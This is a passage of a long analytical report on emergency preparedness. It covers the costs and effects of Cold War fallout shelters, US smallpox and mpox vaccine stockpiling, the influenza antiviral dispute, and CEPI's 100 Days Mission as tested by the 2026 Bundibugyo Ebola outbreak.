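The number of lives shelters would have saved depends on how the Soviet Union would have responded to them. If Soviet planners would have aimed 400 working missiles at American cities whatever the Americans did, shelters would have raised the share of people surviving from 30 to 52 percent, saving 46 million more people. If they would have stopped at 100 missiles had there been no shelters, but built another 350 because of them, half the population would have survived with or without shelters.

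The evidence is indirect but favours the first supposition. The analysts already expected a Soviet force of up to 750 missiles in 1970, about 600 of which would work, when the United States had stocked shelters for only a small part of its population. Soviet strategic forces kept growing in the 1970s as American civil defence shrank, so most of that growth cannot have been a response to American shelters. Nobody can say how much more the Soviet Union would have added if the Gaither programme had gone ahead.

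### Whether shelters would have saved anyone

People who call civil defence futile may mean that it saves nobody, that it saves too few people for the money, or that it makes war more likely. These claims need separate answers, since one can be false and another true.

Albert Thomas came close to saying that shelters save nobody. He liked to recount a conversation with the mayor of Hamburg, who had concluded from the wartime raids that the best place to be during a raid was outdoors. That may have been sound advice for Hamburg, but it was bad advice for fallout, which is most dangerous to people in the open.

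Fallout shelters work because earth and concrete absorb most of the radiation and because fallout decays quickly at first. *Damage Limiting* estimated that people using existing buildings without a programme would receive on average about a quarter of the outdoor dose, and people in the proposed shelters less than a thirty-fifth. As a rule of thumb, radiation falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so the level at one hour drops to a tenth after seven hours and a hundredth after two days. Somebody outside the blast zones who can stay under cover for a week or two has a good chance of avoiding a fatal dose.

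Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) has a table of possible outcomes of a nuclear war, ranging from 2 million American dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Kahn objected to treating all of these as the same catastrophe, and argued that a government could prepare in ways that would make the outcome less severe. The death tolls were based on calculations of weapons effects, but the recovery times were his own judgement, and nobody had experience to check them against.

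Government studies supported him on the deaths. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* found that a full set of fallout shelters would save 20 to 30 percent of the population, or 40 to 60 million people, over a wide range of attacks. Blanchard goes further and claims that every government study of civil defence in the period showed it would save tens of millions of lives. He worked for the agency that ran the programme, and the studies he relies on were computer models that assumed most people would reach a shelter and stay there. The results depend heavily on that assumption. For blast shelters, the Pentagon's analysts found that if only half of the intended occupants turned up, instead of nine-tenths, the number of survivors would fall by 10 percent of the whole population, or about 21 million people.

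The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress with no civil defence programme of its own, produced *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) at the request of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. *The OTA Study*, a summary on the website Atomic Archive, says the office estimated that a large attack on American military and economic targets, hitting 250 cities with 7,800 megatons, would kill between 100 million and 165 million people. The Pentagon's figures for an attack with 400 missiles were similar, at about 147 million dead without shelters and 101 million with them. The office found that even a "limited" attack on military targets could kill as many as 20 million. *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*, in Physics Today, reports that the office judged some assumptions behind the Pentagon's lower estimates for such an attack to be unreasonable.

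The office accepted that effective shelter or evacuation could save lives, but doubted that a programme to provide them would necessarily succeed. It asked whether people would "really react as planned", and noted that survivors would need food, medical supplies and some way of adapting to a society that no longer worked. It considered these indirect effects at least as important as the immediate deaths, though it could not calculate them. The millions saved by shelters in the models are therefore people still alive some weeks after the attack, and it is unknown how many of them would be alive a year later.

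Switzerland acted on Kahn's side of the argument. Because it was neutral and had no nuclear weapons, its planners worried mostly about a war between its neighbours and the resulting fallout. A 1963 federal law required anyone putting up a new building to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. The cost became part of ordinary construction, and the work continued whether or not there was a crisis. By the early 2000s, after about forty years, the country had more shelter places than residents. No American programme kept its funding for nearly that long, though no attack has tested the Swiss shelters.

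The claim that civil defence saves nobody is therefore wrong about fallout shelters, but it is much closer to the truth for people near the explosions and for crisis relocation without several days' warning.

### Whether it cost too much

A fallout programme was cheap for each life it might save. Dividing $5.8 billion by the 46 million extra survivors in the 400-missile case gives about $125 a person in 1964 money. But the money would be spent whether or not there was a war, so if the chance of such an attack during the life of the shelters was one in a hundred, the cost was about $12,500 per expected life saved. That is still far less than governments readily pay to prevent a death. The estimate covers only the initial investment. Upkeep would raise it, as would the supplies survivors would need afterwards, for which the analysts set aside nothing.

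The cheapest part was 70 million fallout shelter places in existing buildings, which *Damage Limiting* estimates would cost only $70 million. In the 400-missile case, these would raise the share of people surviving from 30 to 38 percent, or by about 17 million people. Kennedy's survey was much the same programme. In 1957 the FCDA had wanted $32 billion for shelters, and by 1964 the estimate for protecting everyone had fallen to less than a fifth of that, perhaps partly because the survey had found so many usable basements.

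Critics had a stronger case against blast shelters, which people would need in the cities themselves. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* found that extending them from the 23 largest urban areas to the largest 100 would cost about $12 billion and save another 4 or 5 percent of the population, which is still not much more than $1,000 for each person saved. But the analysts were unsure that people would reach the shelters in time or could dig themselves out of the rubble. They preferred to spend the money on missile defence, which would save about as many people and some of the factories too, although an attacker could offset it for less than it had cost.

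Eisenhower objected that the country could not afford the $25 billion the Gaither report called for, and he had a point, since that was more than half a year's military spending. By 1964 this objection was harder to defend, because the September estimate for shelters had fallen to $5.2 billion, of which the federal government would pay $2.9 billion. Congress nevertheless kept arguing as if shelters would cost Caldwell's $300 billion.

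### Whether it made war more likely

Hoegh told the National Security Council in 1958 that shelters would strengthen deterrence, because an enemy who believed Americans could survive an attack would also believe they were willing to retaliate. Critics of Reagan's programme accepted that premise but concluded that civil defence would weaken deterrence. They saw the programme as part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war, meant to "make nuclear war plans credible to the Soviets and acceptable to Americans." A Soviet leader who thought the United States could survive retaliation might fear an American first strike and be tempted to attack before it came.

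Both arguments depend on the other side believing that the shelters would work. The United States never had such shelters between 1951 and 1983, so its experience is weak evidence of what effective ones would have done. The timing of the programme does count against one version of the critics' claim, because in 1950, 1961 and 1962 enthusiasm for civil defence followed the crisis. Nothing in Blanchard's account suggests that shelters made Kennedy bolder over Cuba, when the stocking of shelters had barely begun.

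The record also gives little support to the fear that shelters would make the public complacent. Kennedy's July 1961 speech on Berlin set off what officials called "shelter mania", and the quarrel that followed alarmed people enough that he decided to keep civil defence low-key afterwards.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Several of the negotiators later said that in doing so both sides had accepted that each must remain able to destroy the other. By that logic, shelters good enough to protect almost everyone would be as destabilising as good missile defences. Blanchard thinks this is probably why the Nixon administration turned down its advisers' more ambitious proposals. Fallout shelters alone could not have protected that many people, because even with them about 100 million Americans would have died in the 400-missile attack.

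Crisis relocation is the part of American civil defence most open to the charge. Emptying the cities takes days and cannot be hidden, and an opponent who sees it happening has a reason to attack before it is finished. Schlesinger wanted the plan so that the United States could respond in kind if the Soviet Union tried to intimidate it by evacuating its cities, which means that he would have treated a Soviet evacuation as a threat. The 1966 letter to Johnson had similarly warned that leaders might find any visible preparation "too provocative or too alarming" to order in the middle of a crisis. Shelters that already exist avoid most of this problem, and the Swiss ones avoided it entirely because Switzerland had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten anyone.

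## Stockpiling smallpox vaccine and other medical countermeasures

Unlike Swiss shelters, which could be built once and left in place, medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for a disease threat) expire. A government that stockpiles them has to keep buying replacements for as long as it fears the disease. The United States has done this for more than twenty years against smallpox, which nobody has caught naturally since the 1970s.

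The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Only two authorised collections of the virus remain, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024). Countries stopped vaccinating as the disease disappeared, the United States in 1972, so most people alive today have no immunity. The Soviet Union had prepared the virus as a weapon during the Cold War, and American planners feared that someone still held an undeclared sample.

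Smallpox is unusually well suited to stockpiling because a vaccine already existed and the virus changes so slowly that old vaccine still works against it. Vaccination within about three days of exposure can usually prevent the disease. But a factory needs many months to make vaccine for a whole country, so a government that ordered it only after an attack would get it far too late. If the doses are already in a warehouse, the government only has to deliver and administer them. However, a stockpile for one disease does little against others, and an attacker who knows about it can choose a different pathogen. This limitation led to later interest in vaccine technologies that can be adapted to a pathogen not known in advance.

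### Buying vaccine after 2001

In the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, the US government had about 15 million doses of smallpox vaccine, all decades old. It ordered some 200 million doses of a modern version, later named ACAM2000, and took over tens of millions of old doses that a manufacturer had kept frozen. These doses went into the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medicines and supplies that dates from 1999, according to *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) by ASPR, the part of the US health department (HHS) that now runs the stockpile. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Box the Pox* (2024) reports that by 2022 the stockpile held enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country.

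Both the old vaccine and ACAM2000 contain a live virus related to smallpox that multiplies in the skin. In the 1960s about one in a thousand people vaccinated had a reaction serious enough to need medical attention, and about one in a million died. The danger is greater for people with weakened immunity, and there are more of them now because of HIV, organ transplants and cancer treatment. The government therefore wanted a vaccine whose virus could not multiply in human cells. Companies had little reason to develop one because no ordinary customer would buy it.

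Congress responded with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years. It let the government contract to buy a countermeasure years before regulators had licensed it, which gave the developer a guaranteed customer. The first big contract, for VaxGen's new anthrax vaccine, ended in 2006 without any deliveries. But under the smallpox contract, the Danish company Bavarian Nordic delivered millions of doses of the gentler vaccine, now called Jynneos, from 2010, although regulators did not license the vaccine until 2019. HHS puts the government's spending on Jynneos at $1.94 billion over two decades.

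BioShield pays for early purchases of a product. After that, the stockpile's annual budget is supposed to cover replacements, but BioShield did not increase that budget.

### The campaign to vaccinate health workers

On 13 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the government would offer smallpox vaccine to the people who would respond first to an attack. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), by an Institute of Medicine committee that had advised the government throughout, describes three planned phases. About 500,000 health workers would volunteer within 30 days, followed by up to 10 million health workers, police officers and firefighters, and from 2004 by any member of the public who insisted. By 25 July 2003, six months after the start, the program had 38,004 civilian volunteers according to the Institute of Medicine, less than 8 percent of the target for the first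 month, and the second phase never really began.

In two surveys in late 2002, 61 and 73 percent of the health workers questioned, most of them in emergency departments, said they would take the smallpox vaccine. When it was offered, health workers weighed a known risk against a benefit they could not estimate.

The side effects became news in late March 2003, when three people died of heart attacks within weeks of vaccination. Later analysis found no more heart attacks than expected among that many people of their age and health. The vaccine did cause inflammation of the heart, a previously unrecognised effect, with 21 suspected or probable civilian cases by the end of the year, or roughly one for every 1,900 people vaccinated. Weekly vaccinations, previously 3,000 to 5,000, fell below 1,500 and then to a few hundred.

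The threat was in doubt from the start. When Bush announced the campaign, he said the government had no information that a release was imminent. Many health workers connected the campaign with the coming invasion of Iraq, and interest waned further after Bush declared major combat there over. The Senate Intelligence Committee later judged the evidence that Iraq had smallpox virus to be weak.

When vaccinations began, the law protected manufacturers and vaccination clinics from lawsuits but set up no fund to compensate nurses who fell ill from the vaccine or patients who caught the vaccine virus from them. Unions and hospital associations objected, and some states waited for a remedy. Bush signed a compensation law on 30 April 2003, more than three months after the first vaccinations.

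None of these seems to have been decisive by itself. Even at 5,000 people a week, the best rate before the heart cases, the first phase would have taken almost two years. The compensation law did not revive vaccination rates, though by then the heart scare may have put people off for good. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), an audit for Congress, found that the campaign was behind schedule from its first day, when only one state began vaccinating. Local health departments also found the campaign expensive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had estimated $10 to $15 per person, while two associations of health officials later calculated averages of $204 and $265.

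It is harder to say how much the shortfall mattered. The CDC later argued that as few as 50,000 vaccinated people could mount an effective response, but gave no evidence for that number. The vaccine also works if given shortly after exposure, so hospitals could vaccinate their staff on the day of an attack. According to the trade report *RAND study*, researchers at the think tank RAND estimated in January 2003 that vaccinating 10 million health workers would kill about 25 of them. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 100, vaccinating them would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 2,500 lives in an attack. The government never published an estimate of that chance, so volunteers had to guess.

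### What it costs to keep doses in date

Jynneos in its original liquid form had an official shelf life of three years. To keep a fixed number of doses in date, a government has to replace a third of them every year, and the yearly cost is the number of doses times the price per dose, divided by the shelf life.

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, agreed to pay $65 a dose, according to *Mpox Vaccine Manufacturer’s Excessive Price, Trump Administration Cuts Compromise Access*, a press release from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against the price. Each person needs two doses. At that price, keeping a stock of 28 million doses means buying 9.3 million a year for about $607 million. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger stock, and for a vaccine that lasts ten years.

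| Doses kept in date | People covered | Yearly cost, 3-year shelf life | Yearly cost, 10-year shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | 2.75 million | $119 million | $36 million |
| 28 million | 14 million | $607 million | $182 million |
| 132 million | 66 million | $2.86 billion | $858 million |

The largest stock is the reported full American requirement for Jynneos. The President requested $750 million for the entire stockpile in the 2026 budget, and buying even the amount in the middle row would use four-fifths of that money. The American price may differ from UNICEF's, and the totals exclude storage and transport.

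Governments can reduce the cost of a vaccine stockpile in several ways. They can have the vaccine freeze-dried so that it lasts longer, or pass on doses near expiry to clinics that will use them. Regulators can test old doses and extend their expiry dates. Governments can also store the vaccine in bulk and bottle it only in an emergency. Bulk vaccine keeps for years longer, but bottling adds to the preparation time and has to be done while the disease is spreading.

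### The mpox outbreak of 2022

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a milder relative of smallpox. Doctors had known of human cases in Africa since 1970, and in 2003 the United States had an outbreak of 47 cases that began with pet prairie dogs. Health authorities therefore had decades of lead time and a vaccine, Jynneos, that was already licensed for both diseases.

When the first American case of the 2022 mpox outbreak appeared on 18 May, the US stockpile had only 2,400 usable doses of the Jynneos smallpox vaccine, enough for 1,200 people. About 28 million doses had expired by 2017, according to a Becker's Hospital Review summary of reporting by The New York Times (another Times article put the loss at some 20 million). Officials had repeatedly decided against refilling the stock and had spent the money on developing a freeze-dried version.

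Another 372,000 doses were in Denmark, ready to ship. ASPR later stressed that it ordered them when the United States had only 35 known cases. *U.S. Could Have Had Many More Doses of Monkeypox Vaccine This Year* (WRAL, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that the government waited weeks after the first case to request most of them. A pending Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection of the manufacturer's plant held up roughly 786,000 more. The government also owned vaccine in bulk but hesitated to have it bottled. An HHS spokesperson told CNN (2022) that "once you remove it from bulk, you lose years of shelf life."

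The stockpile still held plenty of ACAM2000, and the CDC had a procedure for using it against mpox. But the vaccine contains a live virus that multiplies in the body, which makes it dangerous for people with HIV. The outbreak mostly affected men who have sex with men, and a disproportionate number of them had HIV, so ACAM2000 was unsuitable for many of the people who needed protection.

Cases peaked in early August, about the time HHS declared an emergency. The FDA then let clinics inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin, which allowed them to give about 1.26 million doses from fewer than a million vials, according to ASPR's *U.S. MPV Vaccine Supply Strategy* (2023). GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) reports 31,277 American cases and 55 deaths by November 2023. It attributes the decline in cases to several concurrent factors, so nobody can say how many infections an earlier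 supply would have prevented.

Officials made a mistake by running the old stock down almost to nothing before the new version had a licence. They had a reasonable case for letting it lapse, since their job was to prepare for smallpox, they had enough ACAM2000 for everyone, and a longer-lasting vaccine would have cut costs in every later year. But they could have kept a tenth of the 28 million doses for about $61 million a year at UNICEF's price, and that would have been more than twice what American clinics used in the whole outbreak.

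After May 2022 the government ordered 5.5 million more vials. By mid-2023 it held nearly 7 million doses, according to Public Citizen. The group later complained that hundreds of thousands of doses promised to African countries were about to expire.

### Masks that nobody replaced

The stockpile's managers had made a similar mistake with masks. They sent out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. The money for the 2009 response ran out, and the managers spent their regular budget on drugs and vaccines that were not sold commercially, since hospitals could buy masks from ordinary suppliers.

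That reasoning failed in early 2020, when hospitals everywhere tried to buy masks at once and China, which made a large share of them, needed its own. The stockpile had about 12 million unexpired N95s, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

Replacing the 85 million masks would have helped less than critics sometimes suggest, because they would have lasted nine days if the need were spread evenly over a year. That would have been useful in the weeks when nurses were reusing masks, but only factories able to expand production quickly could have met the rest of the demand. Congress increased the stockpile's funding after the shortage began. Healthcare Dive reports that the stockpile received $6.1 billion in COVID-19 relief money for supplies in 2020 and 2021, compared with nearly $5 billion for everything unrelated to COVID-19 from 2015 to 2021.

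### The dispute over influenza antivirals

Specialists disagree about whether influenza drugs work well enough to be worth stockpiling. In the mid-2000s many governments stockpiled Tamiflu, a drug from the Swiss company Roche, because they feared that a deadly bird flu would begin to spread between people. Britain had spent about £424 million on the drug by 2013.

In April 2014 Cochrane, a network of researchers that reviews medical trials, published a new assessment of Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. Its reviewers had spent years pressing the manufacturers for the full internal reports of their trials, because journals had published only some of the results. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 but made more patients vomit. They found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that it prevented pneumonia, and concluded that the trials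 did not support stockpiling.

Roche rejected the conclusion, and the CDC continued to recommend the drug. Supporters cited records of more than 29,000 patients hospitalized with the 2009 pandemic strain. The odds of dying were about a fifth lower among patients given a drug of this type, and early treatment was associated with a larger reduction. Roche had helped fund that work, though, and such records can make a drug look more effective than it is, because patients must survive long enough to be treated. A 2015 reanalysis of Roche's trials, also funded by the company, reported fewer hospital admissions among patients who actually had influenza. The rate was 0.6 percent for those on the drug and 1.7 percent for those on placebo, based on about thirty admissions in total.

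Part of the disagreement is about which patients to count. Cochrane's figure for symptoms covers everyone who took the drug for what looked like influenza, including people who did not have it. That is the right group to count in an ordinary winter, because doctors seldom wait for a test. At the height of a pandemic, most such patients would have the pandemic virus, so the result for confirmed cases would be more accurate.

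The more important gap in the evidence is that the trials mostly enrolled otherwise healthy people with seasonal influenza, few of whom were likely to die of it, whereas governments bought the drug to prevent deaths in a severe pandemic. A large randomised trial in hospitals in 2009 could have gone a long way towards settling whether it does, but nobody ran one. A government can still reasonably buy a drug that might save lives in a catastrophe, provided it presents the purchase as a gamble. The drug also works best when taken within two days of the first symptoms, so patients have to get it quickly. The United States still replaces the influenza antivirals in its stockpile as they expire, and the stockpile now includes a newer drug, baloxavir.

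### The stockpile in 2026

The costs that BioShield postponed are now coming due. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that restocking products BioShield first paid for would cost the stockpile $126 million in 2025 and $947 million in 2029, which is more than the $750 million that the President requested for the whole stockpile in 2026. ASPR puts the stockpile's needs for 2025 to 2029 at $8.2 billion and expects about half of that if funding stays at the 2026 level. The estimate comes from the agency that would spend the money, and it ignores competing priorities. But the plan for Jynneos is modest. ASPR cut its earlier estimates for several products, and it now plans $120 million a year for Jynneos from 2027, which would keep only about 5.5 million doses in date at UNICEF's price and the old shelf life. The freeze-dried version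 is now licensed, so the same money should eventually keep more doses in date.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile*, smallpox and anthrax accounted for three-quarters of the stockpile's spending on countermeasures unrelated to COVID-19 between 2015 and 2021. The National Academies judge that the country's smallpox stock is now far more robust, though the size of the threat is uncertain. GAO found that the stockpile had most of the recommended types of product for other threats, but often not enough of them.

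Some of the smallpox money also keeps manufacturers in business. Only two companies supply the licensed vaccines, and Emergent BioSolutions, which makes ACAM2000, depends heavily on government orders. AllOnGeorgia's *US to Purchase $170 Million in Smallpox Vaccines for Stockpiling* reports that in 2019 the government agreed to buy about $170 million worth of ACAM2000 in the first year, with a target of $2 billion over ten years. If the government stopped buying because it had enough, it might have nobody to order from when the stock expired.

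ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* explains that, since an executive order of March 2025, the federal government has been encouraging states to store ordinary supplies such as masks themselves, with advice from the stockpile's staff. The federal stockpile concentrates on products with no commercial supply. Much the same division left the federal stockpile short of masks in 2020, and the current arrangement will work better only if the states buy masks and replace them.

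ASPR has also begun a separate reserve of the active ingredients of common medicines, including antibiotics and painkillers, and stored the first of them at the end of 2025, according to its *Strengthening America’s Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). Ingredients generally keep longer than finished medicines and cost less to store, but like bulk vaccine, they have to be made into doses after the emergency starts.

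## Vaccines for unknown pathogens and the 100 Days Mission

A government can stockpile vaccine against smallpox because it knows which virus to prepare for. Nobody could have stored a vaccine against COVID-19 before 2020, because the virus was new to science, and the same would be true of a pathogen that somebody built or altered in order to release it. Scientists need the pathogen's genetic sequence before they can design a vaccine to match, so some people will always fall ill first. Preparation can still shorten the wait. When the first COVID-19 vaccine became available in December 2020, the world had recorded almost 70 million cases. A vaccine in April would have arrived when there were just over 2 million, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*

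CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. In 2021 it proposed what became the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for its first authorisation, and for manufacture at scale, within 100 days of recognising a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The G7 and G20 governments endorsed the goal that year. In 2026 a large outbreak of a rare Ebola-causing virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo showed how far the work had progressed.

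### What can be ready before the virus appears

Fewer than 30 families of viruses cause disease in humans, according to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), and a new human virus will probably belong to one of them. Viruses in the same family are often similar in the part that a vaccine should target. Researchers can therefore make a vaccine against a representative member of each dangerous family, test it in people and keep the design. When a related virus appears, they can adapt that prototype instead of starting from nothing. CEPI calls a collection of such prototypes a vaccine library.

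Quick adaptation also needs a platform, meaning a vaccine technology that makers can adapt to a new pathogen by changing one component. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that make the recipient's cells produce a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. To target a different virus, the maker changes the instructions and keeps the rest of the product and most of the manufacturing process. A viral-vector vaccine delivers its instructions inside a harmless virus. The University of Oxford's version, ChAdOx1, was the basis of the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine.

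Work on earlier viruses helped researchers develop COVID-19 vaccines faster in 2020. Scientists who had studied SARS and MERS, two other coronaviruses, already knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the shape that best provokes immunity. In 2016, BARDA, the US agency that funds medical countermeasures, awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop mRNA vaccines against the unrelated Zika virus. Using data from its Zika and MERS projects, Moderna made the first batches of its COVID-19 vaccine 42 days after the virus's sequence became public, and began testing it in people three weeks later.

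CEPI's other preparations concern the steps after design. Hospitals and research centres agree on trial protocols in advance, so they can enrol volunteers at once. Factories reserve capacity that they can switch to a new vaccine within days, which CEPI calls keeping them "warm". Regulators review the unchanging parts of a platform before any outbreak, so developers do not have to resubmit the same safety data. Laboratories agree on standard tests of the immune response, and surveillance agencies agree on when to share sequences and raise the alarm.

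### Shortening the 326 days

The genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus became public on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days, AstraZeneca's 354 and Novavax's 706. Vaccines in earlier decades typically took five to ten times as long as the first COVID-19 vaccines. Developers saved much of the time by overlapping steps, merging trial phases and starting commercial production before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They also cut the idle time between steps from about twelve months to less than three weeks.

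CEPI and the consultancy McKinsey interviewed 46 people from companies, regulators and research bodies to estimate how much more time developers could save. The table compares CEPI's estimates with its plan for 100 days.

| Step | COVID-19 developers | Best existing methods combined | 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory tests and first batch | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | about 5 weeks |
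| Early trials for safety, dose and immune response | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | about 8 weeks |
| Large trial of whether the vaccine prevents disease | about 16 weeks | about 15 weeks | after first authorisation |
| Filing and review | about 5 weeks | about 3 weeks | about 1 week |
| Whole process | 326 days at best | 250–300 days | about 100 days |

Preparation helps most in the first and last rows. A prototype shortens the design work, and regulators can read data as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete file. An article in PDA Letter, a magazine for drug manufacturers, identifies growing cells and testing each batch before release as manufacturing steps where time could be saved.

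The large trial, called an efficacy trial, is much harder to shorten because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. For example, they might need 60 cases among unvaccinated volunteers to judge the vaccine. If one person in a thousand catches the disease each month, a group of 15,000 will produce 15 cases a month and the trial will take four months. Researchers can recruit more people or go where the disease is spreading fastest, but they still have to wait for cases to occur. Even with the best existing methods, CEPI expects this trial to take 15 weeks, or 105 days, which is longer than the whole 100-day target.

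CEPI's plan meets the target by moving the efficacy trial to after the first authorisation. Regulators would authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk on evidence that it produces a strong immune response, and the trial would run while those people were using it. The earlier trials are also hard to shorten, because researchers usually wait 14 to 21 days to see a full immune response, and some vaccines need a second dose four weeks after the first. CEPI hopes to find earlier signs in the blood that predict protection. Without a known link between some measurable response and protection, regulators would have to authorise a vaccine with little evidence that it protects people, or wait for the efficacy trial.

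### The deaths a faster vaccine might have prevented

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how a vaccine ready in 100 days would have changed the pandemic. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 180 countries and territories, leaving out China. They then reran the model with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it actually did. The table gives the deaths averted by the end of 2021, in millions, under different assumptions about lockdowns and other restrictions.

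| Restrictions | Earlier vaccine alone | Earlier vaccine, more manufacturing and stronger health systems |
|---|---|---|
| As they were in reality | 8.33 | 11.01 |
| Lifted gradually once older people had vaccine, schools first | 7.12 | 10.30 |
| Lifted within two months of reaching vaccination targets | 5.76 | 9.20 |

The first figure, 8.33 million, is 57 percent of the excess deaths in the period. It assumes that governments would have kept their restrictions for as long as they did, although an earlier vaccine was supposed to let them lift restrictions sooner. The paper describes the 11.01 million as unlikely for the same reason. In the bottom row, countries would have spent an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions, but fewer lives would have been saved.

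The assumption about supply matters more. In the left-hand column each country vaccinates at its historical pace, only 232 days earlier, so factories would have had to deliver in April 2020 what they delivered in December. Companies used the months in between to build that capacity, and AstraZeneca began commercial-scale production only in early summer. A vaccine authorised on day 100 would have been scarce unless the factories had been ready, so the estimate depends on earlier manufacturing capacity as well as faster science. Barnsley and colleagues also acknowledge that people might have behaved differently with a vaccine in sight, and that earlier vaccination might have changed how the virus evolved. CEPI paid for the study, though the researchers report that funders had no part in its design or analysis.

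*Mathematical modelling of the 100 day target for vaccine availability*, a separate study of possible future pandemics in Indonesia, found that the benefit depended on the public's willingness to be vaccinated and steady delivery as well as an early start. Barnsley drew much the same lesson from his own results, telling the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that the mission is "more than the scientific effort to develop vaccines faster".

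### The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026

Bundibugyo virus is one of several related viruses that cause Ebola. Scientists have known about it since 2007, when they identified it in Uganda, but no vaccine against it had reached human trials by 2026. The licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, targets the more common Zaire virus. Companies had little prospect of selling a Bundibugyo vaccine. In *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*, Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, blames the market for the lack of one.

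The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the outbreak an international emergency on 17 May 2026. One hundred days later, on 25 August, CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reported two Bundibugyo vaccines in Phase 1, the first and smallest stage of human trials. Regulators had authorised none. By the end of November, the Congolese authorities had confirmed more than 12,000 cases and about 6,000 deaths.

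Work on related viruses had given researchers possible vaccine targets, some early designs and blood samples from survivors. Oxford and Moderna had already used their vaccine platforms in people on a large scale. Within three days of the emergency declaration, CEPI activated six networks it had set up in advance, covering laboratories, animal testing, epidemiology, manufacturing, trials and regulation. The Uganda Virus Research Institute could start adapting its existing tests to Bundibugyo. One of its researchers told CEPI that without the earlier investment the team would have been "just observing".

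The Serum Institute of India, a large vaccine maker working with Oxford, produced about 620,000 doses within two weeks, according to Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026). CEPI counts the two weeks from when the institute received the essential materials.

Oxford vaccinated its first volunteer within 12 weeks of the first report of the outbreak to WHO, and Moderna did so after 13 weeks. CEPI describes some of these milestones as faster than in the COVID-19 pandemic. Oxford was faster than in 2020, when it took almost 15 weeks from the publication of the sequence. Moderna was slower, because in 2020 it took only nine weeks from publication, and counting from the first report to WHO would add less than two weeks.

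There was also no substantial data on Bundibugyo vaccines built on fast platforms, and little was known about whether the existing Ebola vaccines would protect against the Bundibugyo virus. Laboratories had samples and reagents but lost time arranging to move them across borders, a delay CEPI attributed to governance as much as to logistics. Researchers had no quick way to measure the immune response, so even if the early trials had finished in time, regulators would have lacked the evidence that the 100-day plan relied on for authorising a vaccine.

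A vaccine platform with a good medical record helps little at first if no factory is ready to use it. One of the two candidates that WHO recommended in May fell behind the others. The International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI) based it on the same type of viral vector as Ervebo, so it was the candidate most closely related to a vaccine already known to work against Ebola, and it needed only one dose. But at day 100 CEPI was still arranging for another laboratory to take on its manufacturing process.

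### From doses in storage to an efficacy trial

The efficacy trial, called Tumaini, began vaccinating people in the eastern city of Bunia on 23 October, according to UA.News' *DR Congo begins Bundibugyo virus vaccine trials*. It started with Ervebo because laboratory and animal tests suggest it may offer some protection against Bundibugyo. The trial added Oxford's vaccine on 30 November, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). That was day 197 of the emergency and 140 days after Reuters reported that the doses existed.

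Some of that interval was unavoidable, because WHO's advisers needed results from the Phase 1 trial before they could recommend the vaccine for Tumaini. But some of it was avoidable. At day 100 the trial's organisers were still writing the protocol, assembling the partners and preparing to apply for ethical and regulatory approval, although CEPI's 2022 plan had called for a trial network with agreed protocols before an outbreak. Both preparations were needed, because the factory's speed was of little use until the trial could begin.

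Tumaini enrolls the contacts of confirmed patients, a method called ring vaccination. Contacts run a much higher risk than the general public, so researchers need fewer volunteers. If one in twenty unvaccinated contacts fell ill, 1,200 of them would produce the 60 cases in the earlier example. But the method depends on finding the contacts. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that new cases were still appearing among people health workers were not monitoring, in a region where violence hampers the response.

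At the start of December 2026 there was still no approved vaccine against Bundibugyo. Moderna's doses had arrived in the Congo but had not entered the trial. Moderna and the Uganda Virus Research Institute were starting a further safety trial with about 224 volunteers, some only a year old, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). Researchers were also testing a pill, Gilead's obeldesivir, in people recently exposed to the virus. None of the organisers has given a date for efficacy results.

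### What a tested candidate changes

Recent outbreaks of related viruses suggest how much time an existing candidate vaccine saves.

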